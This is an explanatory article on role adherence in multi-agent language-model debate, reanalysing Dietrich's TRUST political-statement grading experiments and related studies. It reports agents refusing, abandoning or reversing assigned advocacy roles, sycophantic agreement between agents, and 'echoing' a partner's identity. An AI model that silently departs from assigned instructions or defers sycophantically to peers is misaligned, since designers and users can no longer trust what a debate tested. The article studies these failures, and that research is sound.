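# How reliably language models keep assigned adversarial roles in multi-agent debate

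## Debate systems, assigned roles and what it means to keep one

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents exchange arguments before a vote, a rule or a judge settles the answer. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An agent is a running copy of such a model with its own instructions. In many debate systems, all the agents have the same instructions. In others, the designer assigns them different roles, with one arguing for a claim, another attacking it and a third deciding. Designers hope this opposition will expose errors that a single model would miss, which requires the agent assigned to oppose to actually do so.

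A model assigned a side in a debate does not always argue for it. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated a contest for public opinion in which a "proponent" agent had to persuade thirty other agents that a claim was true and a "challenger" had to persuade them that it was false. One was the false claim that childhood vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism. The proponent typically opened with "I will not argue that MMR causes autism" and then debunked the claim. A separate model, which could not see which agent had written each message, classified 97% of the proponent's messages as arguing the challenger's side.

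Few people would want a model to behave otherwise on that topic. It is still a problem for the designer, because anyone who trusted the run's label as a contest would conclude that an advocate had argued for the claim and lost, when the thirty agents had heard two debunking campaigns. Nasim and Fay therefore advise researchers to check "side fidelity", meaning whether the messages pursue the assigned objective, before they interpret the outcome. The same caution applies to debates used to vet a medical diagnosis or a business plan. If the critic agreed with the diagnosis or plan from the start, the debate has barely tested it.

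### The parts of a debate system

Each agent starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other text, which states the task and the agent's role. The agents write their opening answers or arguments, and the software copies these into the other agents' next prompts and asks for a reply. One such exchange is a round, and the accumulated record is the transcript. In the usual design, the agent has no other memory of the debate. Its role takes up a few lines at the top of a text that grows each round as other agents' arguments are added.

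*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) shows how common that design is in a survey of 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. Agents pass on their messages word for word in 86.1% of the designs, can look back only at the current debate in 94.7%, and read every other agent's messages in 72.2%. They write at the same time in 47.0% of designs and take turns in 42.4%. Turn-taking matters because an early speaker can anchor those who follow, and few studies control for the order.

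The agents decide the debate's outcome together in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides it in 39.1%. A few designs use a judge only when the agents fail to reach a decision. Of the 97 designs with a formal procedure for reaching the result, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% run until the agents agree. The rest use other methods, such as weighting votes by confidence, averaging numerical scores, or having a judge weigh the arguments.

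Not all of these endings suit an assigned opponent. If a devil's advocate votes for the position it was assigned, its vote doesn't reflect its own view, but if it votes for its own view, it drops the role at the end. A consensus rule is worse because, unless the debate reaches the round limit, it can end only when one of the opponents gives in. A judge avoids this problem because it can choose between two agents that still disagree.

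Besides the debaters themselves, Motger and colleagues found five recurring roles. One agent may hold several of them.

| Role | Share of designs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 38.4% | produces the final decision |
| Summarizer | 21.9% | condenses the debate for the other agents or the judge |
| Leader (moderator) | 17.2% | manages turns, speakers and the course of discussion |
| Verifier | 6.0% | checks facts, code or intermediate results |
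| Editor | 3.3% | writes the final response from the outcome |

Advocates and devil's advocates have no separate row. The survey treats the side an agent must defend as part of its persona, which can include a background (what the agent is supposed to know), a personality (how it argues) and a stance (the position it must defend). An advocate is then a debater with a stance, such as the prosecution or defence in a "trial" of a news item. Since 53.6% of the designs specify no persona at all, agents with an assigned side appear in a minority of the literature.

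### Peers and advocates

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known debate design in which no agent has an assigned position to defend. Several copies of one model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and is prompted to use them in an updated response, and this step can repeat. With three agents and two rounds, debate using the ChatGPT-based model of the time solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never read each other's answers. On grade-school word problems, debate solved 85.0%, a single agent 77.0% and majority voting 81.0%, but the difference between debate and voting was within the reported error.

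One of their examples shows the system working as intended, with a peer giving up its answer twice. The agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 correctly counts 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. Agent 1 confuses the relation between the quantities, tries out values and gets 225. After reading Agent 2's solution, it corrects the rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, which gives 560. After one more exchange, it reaches 595.

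Now suppose Agent 1 had instead been told to defend 225 against every objection, so that a judge could see how well 595 holds up under attack. The same two changes of answer would then be a failure. The judge would probably still pick 595, and sooner, but would have learned nothing about how well it holds up.

One reason to assign adversarial roles is that debating agents tend to agree too readily. Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because models are trained to follow instructions, and found that prompts encouraging stubbornness led to longer debates and better final answers. Angel-and-devil designs go further and instruct one debater to contradict the other. But Motger and colleagues note that an assigned stance can impose a conflict on a task that has none.

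Judging peers and advocates also requires different evidence. When a peer changes its answer, the reason matters, but the transcript may not reveal it. Agent 1's last message, for example, reports only that it agrees. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested for the reason by having five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions. Wherever they disagreed, each agent reconsidered under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their full reasoning. Of 5,200 pairs of agent and question, 3,277 counted as stable when the agent reconsidered alone. More than a third were therefore unstable even without input from peers, though some wavering is unsurprising on questions where the agents already disagreed. A study without the solitary condition would have attributed much of that movement to social pressure. For an advocate,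 changing sides is a failure whatever the cause, though the cause still matters when someone tries to repair the system.

### Ways of dropping a role

Role adherence is the degree to which an agent's output meets the requirements of its assigned role. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) calls this role fidelity and ties it to the stance of the agent's reasoning, regardless of the vocabulary used. An agent can make concessions and still adhere to its role. In the TRUST pipeline, Dietrich's system for rating political statements, each advocate reads the others' scores and reasoning and may revise its own "while remaining in role", according to *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026).

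Take an agent with the brief to argue that a city should close its centre to cars. It can fail in several ways:

- Refusal: it declines to make the case.
- Hedging: it makes the case with so many reservations that little of it is left.
- Abandonment: it moves to a neutral position and weighs the advantages against the drawbacks.
- Reversal: it argues that the centre should stay open to cars.
- Echoing: it is debating with an agent that plays a shopkeeper, and begins to talk as if it owned a shop.

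These can occur together. The MMR proponent, for example, refused in its first sentence and reversed in the next. Studies also define the categories differently. Nasim and Fay use "hedging" for messages that their classifier found took no position, which Dietrich would count as abandonment. Percentages for "hedging" or "abandonment" from different papers are therefore hard to compare without the papers' coding rules.

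Whether an advocate abandons its role or reverses it affects the final answer. If three advocates score a statement +1, 0 and −1 and the system adds up the scores, the total is 0 when all three stay in role. The total falls to −1 if the favourable advocate turns neutral, and to −2 if it reverses, because two advocates then oppose the statement. Dietrich therefore considers reversal more harmful than abandonment.

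*SPASM* (2026) defines echoing as an identity failure in which an agent gives up its assigned identity and adopts the language, perspective or objectives of its conversation partner. Unlike reversal, echoing can happen when there is no claim to argue for or against. In one case from *Echoing* (2025), a customer agent assigned to buy supplies wrote a detailed sales proposal. A classifier that checks only whether an agent is arguing for or against a claim could miss this failure.

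### Neighbouring failures

An agent can stop speaking in its assigned manner and still argue its assigned side. A "gruff prosecutor" who turns polite but keeps prosecuting has undergone persona drift, a gradual departure from an assigned character, but this may not harm the debate. It is more worrying if the prosecutor stays gruff while conceding every charge. For this reason, Dietrich's definition does not include vocabulary.

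Sycophancy towards users also differs from abandoning a role. A sycophantic model bends its answer to fit the opinion of the person it is talking to, whereas an advocate can leave its role with no user present and nobody pressing it. Agents can be sycophantic towards each other too. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in debate as excessive agreement with another agent, at the expense of what the design requires the agent to communicate. An agent that drops its role to please a peer fits this definition well. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), a study of agents that draft constitutions, describes such a case: a "Hegemon", meant to be the adversary, whose contributions agreed with everyone else's.

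For debaters, though, Yao and colleagues look for agents that abandon *correct* answers. This test suits peers, but it would not classify an advocate as sycophantic if it was told to defend a wrong answer and gave in to a correct opponent, even though the advocate would have abandoned its role.

Problem drift concerns the whole discussion. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, use the term for debates whose answers get worse over several rounds as the agents move away from the task. Let $s_r$, between 0 and 1, be the quality of the group's answer after round $r$, measured against a known correct or reference answer. Their measure for a single round is the change

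$$\text{FOCUS}_r = s_r - s_{r-1},$$

and a debate has problem drift over a stretch of rounds if these changes add up to less than zero. Since the intermediate scores cancel, the sum is simply the last score minus the starting score.

In the main experiment, three agents, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 with different expert personas, debated for seven turns on each of ten tasks. On a translation task, 69.9% of debates ended worse than they had begun and 13.2% ended better. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, 5.8% got worse and 3.7% got better. Eight human experts read 170 drifting debates and most often found a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) or a lack of clarity (25%). Two features of the design raise these figures. The agents first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases, so most of each debate came after that. Translations also get a graded score, so a slightly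 worse choice of words counts as drift, while a multiple-choice answer has to change from right to wrong.

Problem drift and role drift can occur without each other. A devil's advocate that talks the group out of a correct answer has kept its role, even though FOCUS is negative. If it instead stops defending a wrong answer, it has failed in its role, but FOCUS may well be positive. A debate system's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether its agents kept or abandoned their roles.

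### When leaving the role is obedience

Departing from an assigned role is a failure only if the role was the agent's highest-priority instruction, and often it is one of several. Dietrich prints the prompt for TRUST's charitable advocate, which has to give political statements the benefit of the doubt. The agent also receives a fact-check of the statement and a rule, given to all the advocates, that when the model's training conflicts with the fact-check, "the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence". If the fact-check contradicts the statement, an advocate that turns critical has departed from its role but is arguably still following its prompt.

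The rule in the prompt ranks the fact-check above the model's training and does not mention the role, but elsewhere in the paper Dietrich describes the rule as ranking the fact-check above the role instructions. A model could reasonably read the prompt as letting the fact-check override the role or as leaving the role in place. Dietrich concluded that the rule suppressed the charitable role for refuted statements, and wrote a second prompt that tells the advocate to look for a valid core even where the fact-check contradicts the statement.

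That comparison matters because the transcript alone cannot show why an advocate changed sides. The advocate may have been following a rule, the evidence may have been strong, or its training may have kept it from arguing for a false claim. Rewriting the rule and running the debate again tests whether the rule was the cause. If the advocate still changes sides, the old wording cannot be the whole explanation.

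## Three advocates judging political statements

In *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, Dietrich (2026) compared the two prompts as part of a wider test of TRUST, a system he built to grade political statements from A to E for democratic quality. He likens the grade to the Nutri-Score, the letter printed on food packaging in several European countries, and says the system is still under development. He designed, ran and analysed the role tests alone.

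A filter first rejects any statement without enough political substance to grade. A fact-checking model then searches the web and passes its findings to three advocates, each of which runs on a different company's model in the production version. The critical advocate (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) looks for evidence and arguments against the statement. The charitable advocate (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) looks for the statement's legitimate core or the good intentions behind it. The balanced advocate (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) takes no position.

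Each advocate writes out its reasoning and gives the statement three scores between −2 and +2, named after the means of persuasion in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Logos is the quality of the factual argument, Ethos is respect towards opponents and social groups, and Pathos is emotional appeal. An ordinary program, not a language model, then combines the scores. As *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* explains, it takes the median of the three advocates' scores on each dimension, adds the medians using fixed weights, and converts the total into a letter. The advocates see and respond to each other's assessments only if their scores are too far apart, and the program then runs again.

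TRUST is therefore more like a panel of reviewers than a courtroom. The advocates first write independently, and if they agree, none of them reads an opposing argument.

### The two sets of runs

Dietrich's results come from two set-ups. In the first, the full pipeline graded 30 English statements five times each, and its three advocates produced 450 texts. These runs came from his earlier experiment on whether advocates favour peers whose model names they can see. For that experiment, he had lowered the threshold for a second round so that more runs would reach one. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* reports that 105 of 150 comparable runs reached a second round. Dietrich does not specify whether the 450 texts come from the first round or the second, so some advocates may have read their peers' assessments before writing.

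In the second set-up, a single advocate received a statement and a fact-check and worked alone, so pressure from an opponent could not have made it drop its role. For each statement, Gemini ran the fact-check five times, and Mistral Large merged the five reports, keeping any finding that appeared in at least two of them. Dietrich tested the charitable role this way on the 30 English statements and on 30 German ones, with five runs per statement, using Claude and then Mistral Large as the advocate. He also tested Gemini alone as the critic, in 150 runs.

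Each set of 30 contains ten statements on economic and social policy, ten on disputed empirical questions and ten on ideologically charged policies. The English set includes the claims that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses, that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral over their full lifecycle, and that broad tariffs protect American workers from unfair competition. The German set covers local equivalents, such as the constitutional limit on government borrowing and the abolition of public broadcasting.

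### What the charitable advocate had to do

The pipeline runs used the Baseline Prompt, which instructs the charitable advocate to interpret ambiguity positively, consider possible good intentions, score borderline cases more generously and ask what positive meaning the speaker could have intended. These instructions all concern doubtful cases. If the fact-check flatly contradicts a statement, there may be no doubt left to resolve in the speaker's favor, and the prompt contains no instruction to defend the statement anyway. The advocate also receives the shared rule that the fact-check takes precedence over the model's training.

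Dietrich wrote the Symmetric Prompt for the single-role tests. It makes giving the benefit of the doubt the advocate's "primary orientation", even for refuted statements, in which the advocate must still look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate political context. The advocate should honestly acknowledge verified contradictions in its Logos score but keep its argument charitable, using the fact-check "to inform your assessment, not to override your charitable stance".

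A faithful response to a refuted statement could therefore give it −1 for Logos and still explain what is reasonable in it. On electric vehicles, for example, the advocate could write that "already carbon-neutral" is false but the speaker is right to consider emissions over the whole lifecycle.

### Four measures of drift

To measure role adherence, Dietrich prompted Mistral Large to label each text critical, balanced or charitable, based on whether it tries to delegitimize the statement's position, stays neutral or tries to legitimize it. The adherence rate is the share of texts whose label matches the assigned role.

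This rate depends on the classifier as well as the advocate. If Mistral Large misclassifies an honest concession as an attack, the advocate's measured adherence falls even though it did nothing wrong. Dietrich had no human-labeled texts to estimate such errors, and at one point he presents the adherence percentages as the classifier's accuracy. They measure that accuracy only if every advocate kept its role, which is the assumption he set out to test.

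He then places the three roles on a scale, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1. These numbers describe the side a text takes and are separate from the Logos, Ethos and Pathos scores. If $a_i$ is the role assigned for text $i$ and $c_i$ is the classifier's label for it, the Expected Drift Distance (EDD) over $N$ texts is the average distance between the two, and the Directional Drift Index (DDI) is the same average with the sign kept:

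$$\text{EDD} = \frac{|c_1 - a_1| + \dots + |c_N - a_N|}{N}, \qquad \text{DDI} = \frac{(c_1 - a_1) + \dots + (c_N - a_N)}{N}.$$

The Role Drift Index (RDI) applies only to the charitable role and only to the texts that failed. With $n_{\text{critical}}$ texts labelled critical and $n_{\text{balanced}}$ labelled balanced, it is

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{2\,n_{\text{critical}} + n_{\text{balanced}}}{2\,(n_{\text{critical}} + n_{\text{balanced}})}.$$

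It equals 0.5 if every failure is an abandonment and 1 if every failure is a reversal. The last measure, Entropy-based Role Stability (ERS), describes how widely the labels spread. If $p_r$ is the share of texts with label $r$, then

$$\text{ERS} = -\sum_r p_r \ln p_r.$$

A higher value means less stability, despite the measure's name. The value is 0 when all texts have the same label and about 1.099 when they divide evenly among the three labels.

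Mistral Large's results as the charitable advocate on the English statements show how these work. Six of its 150 runs are missing. Of the other 144 texts, the classifier labelled 15 critical, 33 balanced and 96 charitable, so adherence was 67%. A critical label is two steps from the assigned role and a balanced label is one step, which gives

$$\text{EDD} = \frac{15 \times 2 + 33 \times 1}{144} = \frac{63}{144} \approx 0.438,$$

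$$\text{RDI} = \frac{15 \times 2 + 33}{2 \times 48} = \frac{63}{96} \approx 0.656.$$

The shares are 0.104, 0.229 and 0.667, so

$$\text{ERS} = 0.236 + 0.338 + 0.270 \approx 0.844.$$

The charitable advocate's DDI is −0.438, which is its EDD with the sign reversed. The charitable role is at the top of the scale, so a text can only match it or fall below it, and every difference in the sum is zero or negative. The critical role is at the bottom, so its DDI equals its EDD. Only the balanced advocate can drift in both directions, so the DDI adds information only for that role.

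This matters because Dietrich recommends the DDI for telling reversal from abandonment. Suppose one charitable advocate reverses its role in 20 of 100 texts, another turns neutral in 40 of 100, and both keep the role in the rest. Both have an EDD of 0.4 and a DDI of −0.4. The RDI separates them, at 1 and 0.5, but doesn't show how often an advocate fails. An advocate whose only failure in 150 texts was a single reversal would also have an RDI of 1. The percentages of texts in which an advocate kept, abandoned or reversed its role are more useful than any of these indices. Mistral kept the charitable role in 67% of texts, abandoned it in 23% and reversed it in 10%.

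The fixed relation between EDD and DDI can be used to check the arithmetic. In his breakdown of Mistral's results by Logos score, Dietrich reports an EDD of 1.375 and a DDI of −1.125 for the texts that scored −1. These values don't fit the relation, so at least one must be wrong. The DDI values across the breakdown add up to the 63 steps of drift computed above, while the EDD values add up to about 73, so the error is probably in the EDD column.

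The ERS has a different problem. Dietrich introduces it as a measure of consistency across runs, but the figure of 0.844 pools all the statements. An advocate that defended 20 statements in every run and attacked 10 in every run would have a high pooled ERS despite being completely consistent. Dietrich also computes the ERS separately for each statement and averages the results, which gives only 0.270 for Mistral, compared with 0.50 for a single statement whose five runs split four to one. Much of the pooled spread therefore comes from differences between statements. An advocate can also have a low ERS while failing to keep its role. On the German statement about abolishing public broadcasting, all five texts were critical when they should have been charitable, so the ERS was a "perfectly stable" 0 and the EDD was at its maximum of 2.

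### Adherence in the pipeline

In the full pipeline, with the Baseline Prompt, the critic and the balanced advocate mostly kept their roles. The charitable advocate rarely did.

| Assigned role | Model | Labelled critical | Labelled balanced | Labelled charitable | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Balanced | GPT-5.2 | 17 | 133 | 0 | 89% |
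| Charitable | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 66 | 15 | 10% |

Of the 450 texts, 150 should have supported the statement. Only 21 did, and 6 of those came from the critic. Claude's failures were split almost evenly between reversal and abandonment.

The balanced advocate's 89% may overstate how reliably it kept its role. The classifier's prompt describes a balanced text as one that treats the issue as whether the statement can be verified, and GPT-5.2 happened to fit that description by using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in almost every text. An advocate that carefully weighed good evidence on both sides might have scored lower.

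A different model played each role, so the table doesn't show whether a result reflects the difficulty of the role or the behaviour of the model. Claude might have been an excellent critic, and Gemini might have done no better than Claude as the charitable advocate.

### Adherence by Logos score

In the single-role test with the Symmetric Prompt, Claude's adherence on the English statements was 39%. Dietrich then grouped the texts by the Logos score the advocate gave in the same run, and did the same for Gemini as the critic.

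| Logos score | Claude as charitable advocate | Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| −1 | 0 of 75 (0%) | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| 0 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| +1 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| +2 | no texts | 0 of 22 (0%) |

Claude kept the charitable role whenever it judged a statement largely plausible, and never when it judged one selectively distorted. Gemini attacked most of the statements it scored negatively and none of the others.

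Dietrich calls Claude's pattern the *Epistemic Floor Effect*. He means that when a statement's factual quality falls below a limit set by the fact-check, an advocate can't stay charitable, whatever the prompt. He calls Gemini's failure *Role-Prior Conflict* because he thinks the model's knowledge from training overrode its instruction to criticize. His example is the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which he regards as the mainstream view in economics. The critic supported this claim in two of five runs. He considers both effects forms of *Epistemic Role Override*, in which the model's "epistemic conviction" about a statement prevails over its assigned role.

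The conflicting information comes from the fact-check in one effect and from training in the other. But both advocates had a fact-check in these tests, and both had been trained on large amounts of text about rent control and minimum wages. To separate the two sources, Dietrich would have had to remove the fact-check in some runs or replace it with one with the opposite conclusion.

Some advocates in the pipeline may not have had a usable fact-check. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* shows one run in detail, on the minimum-wage statement, and in both rounds GPT-5.2 wrote that it had no fact-check to use. If that happened often, evidence from the web can't explain most of the charitable advocate's 135 failures in the pipeline.

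The pipeline and single-role results also don't match well. Gemini kept to its critical role in 78 of 150 texts (52%) when it worked alone, compared with 80% in the pipeline. This 28-percentage-point gap is as large as the one between Claude and Mistral as charitable advocates on the same English statements. The prompts and the presence of peers may explain it, but Dietrich doesn't investigate.

### The advocate grades its own evidence

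The table relates two parts of the same output, since the advocate that wrote the text also chose the Logos score. It therefore doesn't show how adherence relates to the facts.

That makes the pattern partly circular. Both charitable prompts call for higher scores when in doubt, so keeping the role tends to raise the score. An advocate that ignored the facts and decided by coin toss whether to keep its role could show the same pattern. If it praised the statement and scored it +1 whenever it kept the role, and criticized the statement and scored it −1 whenever it dropped the role, its adherence would be 100% at +1 and 0% at −1, exactly as Claude's was.

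The Logos scores seem to depend on the advocate as well as the statement. Claude gave −1 to 75 of its 150 texts on the English statements, while Mistral, in the same role with the same prompt, gave −1 to 32 of 144. Mistral's adherence rose from 31% at a Logos score of −1 to 95% at +1, but it also rose with the Pathos score, which measures emotional appeal, from 24% at 0 to 74% at +1. A fact-check has little to do with whether a statement is stirring, so the simplest explanation is that an advocate arguing in favour of a statement scores it higher on every dimension. Dietrich acknowledges that nobody verified these scores independently and that they show associations, not causes, but he gives this warning about Mistral's breakdown and treats the patterns for Claude and Gemini as confirmation of a mechanism.

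Unlike the coin-tossing advocate, Claude mostly took the same side on a given statement from run to run. Its pooled ERS on the English statements was 1.075, close to the maximum, but the average for individual statements was only 0.217, so something about each statement largely determined whether Claude would defend it.

Claude may be responding to something other than a statement's factual accuracy when it abandons its role. Its adherence was 48% on economic and social policy and 50% on disputed empirical questions, but 18% on the ideologically charged policies. Many of those statements are partly value judgements, such as whether cutting funds to uncooperative cities is a "legitimate policy tool". A model might refuse to defend such a claim because it has learned to avoid taking that side, and a web search wouldn't change this much. Dietrich suggests that Claude may have stronger "normative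 priors" on American controversies. If so, some of the overrides are not purely "epistemic".

The Symmetric Prompt also weakens the charge of circularity, because it explicitly allows the advocate to give a low Logos score and still argue charitably. Claude gave a low score 75 times and, according to the classifier, never made a charitable argument alongside it. Dietrich could have settled how much of this reflects the facts by grouping the texts by an independent score, such as the number of contradictions in the fact-check, which was fixed before the advocate wrote anything. His closest test was to change the fact-check provider, which significantly lowered Claude's adherence on the German statements but had no clear effect on the English ones.

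### How much the prompt explains

Claude's adherence on the English statements was 10% with the Baseline Prompt and 39% with the Symmetric Prompt. The new wording probably helped, but the first figure comes from the pipeline and the second from Claude working alone with a merged fact-check, so the difference can't be attributed to the wording alone.

In the pipeline runs, Claude could plausibly have been following its instructions rather than overriding its role, since that role covered only doubtful cases and the rule put the fact-check first. By the classifier's standard, a charitable advocate should legitimize the statement's claims "where possible", which is more than the Baseline Prompt required.

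The Symmetric Prompt removes most of that excuse. Claude still never defended a statement that it scored −1, so Dietrich concludes that the wording did not cause the floor. Some doubt remains because he reports placing the charitable instruction *before* the fact-check priority rule, which suggests that the rule was still in the prompt. If so, Claude had to choose between the new guidance that he prints and an older instruction to give the fact-check precedence. A run with the rule deleted would have been a cleaner test.

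Mistral's results are stronger evidence against an absolute floor. With the same prompt and the same English statements, the classifier labelled 10 of the 32 texts that Mistral had scored −1 (31%) as charitable. On the German statements, it did so for 17%. Mistral Large was also the classifier and may have favoured its own texts, and the statements it scored −1 may differ from those Claude scored −1. Still, the limit that holds "regardless of prompt design" for Claude did not hold for nearly a third of Mistral's English texts, so it looks like a property of Claude. The MMR proponent in Nasim and Fay's simulation also abandoned a false claim, in a system unrelated to TRUST, so the tendency is not peculiar to Dietrich's prompts.

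How Claude failed at −1 is also less certain than the 0% suggests, because Dietrich prints two different breakdowns of what should be the same 150 texts. The version in the table above is more likely to be right, because it matches his overall figures of 39% adherence and an EDD of 0.993. The other has 71 texts at −1 and four at +2, which gives 41% and an EDD of about 0.79. Both show 0% adherence at −1, but the average drift implies 57 reversals and 18 abandonments in the first version, and about 30 reversals and 41 abandonments in the second, which would mean Claude mostly turned neutral. In both versions, all or nearly all of Claude's failures at a Logos score of 0 were abandonments.

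The 75 texts are also not 75 separate tests. With five runs per statement, they could come from as few as 15 statements, and repeated runs on one statement tend to produce the same label.

### Is refutation stronger than confirmation?

At a Logos score of −1, the charitable advocate kept its role in 0% of texts and the critic in 78%. Dietrich argues that contradicting facts destroy the charitable role completely, whereas supporting facts don't do the same to the critical role. He compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a universal claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it. He suggests that models may have picked up this asymmetry without any training in Popper's philosophy.

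The comparison pairs the wrong cells. A score of −1 means that the facts count against the statement, which makes the charitable advocate's task hard and the critic's easy. The critic's 78% therefore measures its adherence under favourable conditions. On statements that the facts support (+1 and +2), where its task is hard, the critic kept its role in none of 54 texts. The charitable advocate's adherence was also 0% when the facts opposed its role.

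If these results show an asymmetry, it is that Claude kept its charitable role more reliably than Gemini kept its critical one. Claude was charitable every time at a score of +1, where the facts supported its role. Gemini failed to criticize in 22% of texts at −1, even though the facts supported criticism. At a score of 0, Claude kept its role about half the time and Gemini never did, though Gemini gave that score only twice. But Claude and Gemini are different models with different prompts, so these results show little about refutation and confirmation in general.

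Dietrich observed what the advocates wrote, so "conviction" is a further inference. An advocate might write a critical text because it represents the statement as false, because a rule in the prompt seems to require it, or because its developer trained it not to endorse certain positions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes research that could help distinguish these causes. Marks and Tegmark found that language models represent truth as a roughly linear direction in their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A simple test called a probe can read this direction. Li and colleagues found that shifting the activations along such a direction can make a model more truthful, which suggests that the model uses this information when it writes.

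A researcher could use such a probe to check whether the charitable advocate internally represents the statements it abandons as false and the ones it defends as true. If it abandoned many statements that it represented as true, conviction could not explain why it abandoned them. Claude and Gemini are closed models, so outsiders can't run this test on them.

### What a dropped role does to the grade

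Because TRUST takes the median of the advocates' scores, a dropped role doesn't always change the result. Suppose the critical, balanced and charitable advocates give a statement Logos scores of −1, 0 and +1, so the median is 0. If the charitable advocate drops its role and gives 0, the median is still 0. If it reverses its role and gives −1, the median falls to −1.

| Charitable advocate | Scores (critical, balanced, charitable) | Median |
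|---|---|---|
| Keeps its role | −1, 0, +1 | 0 |
| Abandons it | −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Reverses it | −1, 0, −1 | −1 |

An advocate that abandons its role can distort the median. With scores of −1, +1 and +2, the median is +1, but it would drop to 0 if the charitable advocate moved to 0. The median changes when the advocate's score crosses the middle one. If the other two advocates give the same score, that score is the median whether or not the charitable advocate keeps its role.

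Dietrich did not measure how often any of this changed a final grade. He classified the advocates' texts, and a text that argues the wrong side may come with a score of −1 or 0. A lower median on one dimension would change the published letter grade only if it moved the weighted total across a grade boundary. He also had no reference grades, so he couldn't determine whether a reversal made a grade less accurate. If a statement is false, −1 may be the better Logos score, but the system would then have reached it without the charitable reading that the process is supposed to include.

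The minimum-wage run in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* illustrates how an advocate can affect the median less directly, by influencing another advocate's score. In the first round, the critic gave the statement −1 for Logos, and the balanced and charitable advocates both gave 0, so the median was 0. After reading the other two assessments, the balanced advocate lowered its score to −1 and described the statement as somewhat one-sided. If the other two kept their scores, the median fell to −1, whatever score the charitable advocate gave. The charitable advocate could have prevented this only by giving the balanced advocate a reason to stay at 0. If the charitable advocate switches sides, it instead gives the balanced advocate a reason to lower its score, because the balanced advocate then reads two cases against the statement and none for it.

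## Claude Sonnet and Mistral Large in the same role

In the TRUST pipeline, Gemini was always the critic and Claude was always the charitable advocate, so the results couldn't show whether a failure to keep a role came from the role or the model. Dietrich's single-role tests come closer to separating the two by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large the same charitable role, Symmetric Prompt and statements. Mistral kept the role more often, and Dietrich recommends it over Claude for that position in TRUST. He also argues that the models fail in different ways, with Claude switching to the opposing side and Mistral drifting to neutral.

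He ran the comparison in four conditions. The statements were in English or German, and the fact-check came from Gemini 2.5 Flash or from sonar-pro, a model made by the search company Perplexity.

| Statements | Fact-checker | Claude kept the role | Mistral kept the role | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Gemini | 39% | 67% | 28 |
| English | Perplexity | 45% | 59% | 15 |
| German | Gemini | 48% | 68% | 20 |
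| German | Perplexity | 33% | 69% | 36 |

Each percentage is based on 150 texts, except Mistral's in the first row, which is based on 144. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates. Mistral leads in every row, but the two English rows share one set of 30 statements and the two German rows share another, so the four rows are closer to two independent tests than to four.

The gap also varies widely with the kind of statement. With Gemini's fact-checks, the models were almost level on English statements about economic and social policy, where Claude kept the role in 48% of texts and Mistral in 54%. The figures were 50% and 79% on disputed empirical questions, and 18% and 66% on ideologically charged policies. The overall gap of 28 points is therefore a poor guide for choosing a charitable advocate for arguments about the minimum wage. In German, Mistral's lead was more even, at 22, 16 and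 22 points.

Comparisons between the languages are weaker than those between the models, because the German set is not a translation of the English one. The English set says that electric vehicles "are already carbon-neutral", while the German set makes the much safer claim that they are more climate-neutral than cars with combustion engines. Dietrich contrasts a German statement in favour of universal social insurance, which Mistral defended in all five runs, with an English "equivalent" that calls the abolition of tuition fees fiscally irresponsible, which Mistral never defended. Since the German statement supports a redistributive policy and the English one opposes one, Mistral may have responded to the politics of the claims rather than the language.

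### Changing the fact-checker

On the German statements, replacing Gemini's fact-checks with Perplexity's lowered Claude's adherence from 48% to 33%, while Mistral's hardly changed (68% to 69%). Dietrich reports a p-value of 0.007 for Claude's fall, so a difference this large would be rare if the fact-check provider had no effect and the texts were independent.

He attributes this to Perplexity finding more contradictions, an average of 2.5 per German statement compared with Gemini's 1.3. If Claude can't defend a statement once the evidence counts against it, it should abandon its role more often when there are more contradictions. This is a fairer test of the idea than sorting texts by the advocate's own Logos scores.

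The English results fit this explanation less well. Claude's adherence rose with Perplexity, from 39% to 45%, though Dietrich found no significant difference. He gives the number of contradictions only for German. If Perplexity also found more of them in English, his explanation predicts a fall there too. The two providers' reports may also differ in length, wording or choice of sources, any of which could affect an advocate. Dietrich could have tested his explanation by checking whether Claude dropped its role mainly on the German statements for which Perplexity found contradictions that Gemini had missed.

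### Do the two models fail differently?

Dietrich describes Mistral's failure mode as "role abandonment without polarity reversal", in contrast to Claude's "active switch to the opposing stance". His data contradict the description of Mistral. On the English statements with Gemini's fact-checks, the classifier labelled 15 of Mistral's 48 failed texts as critical.

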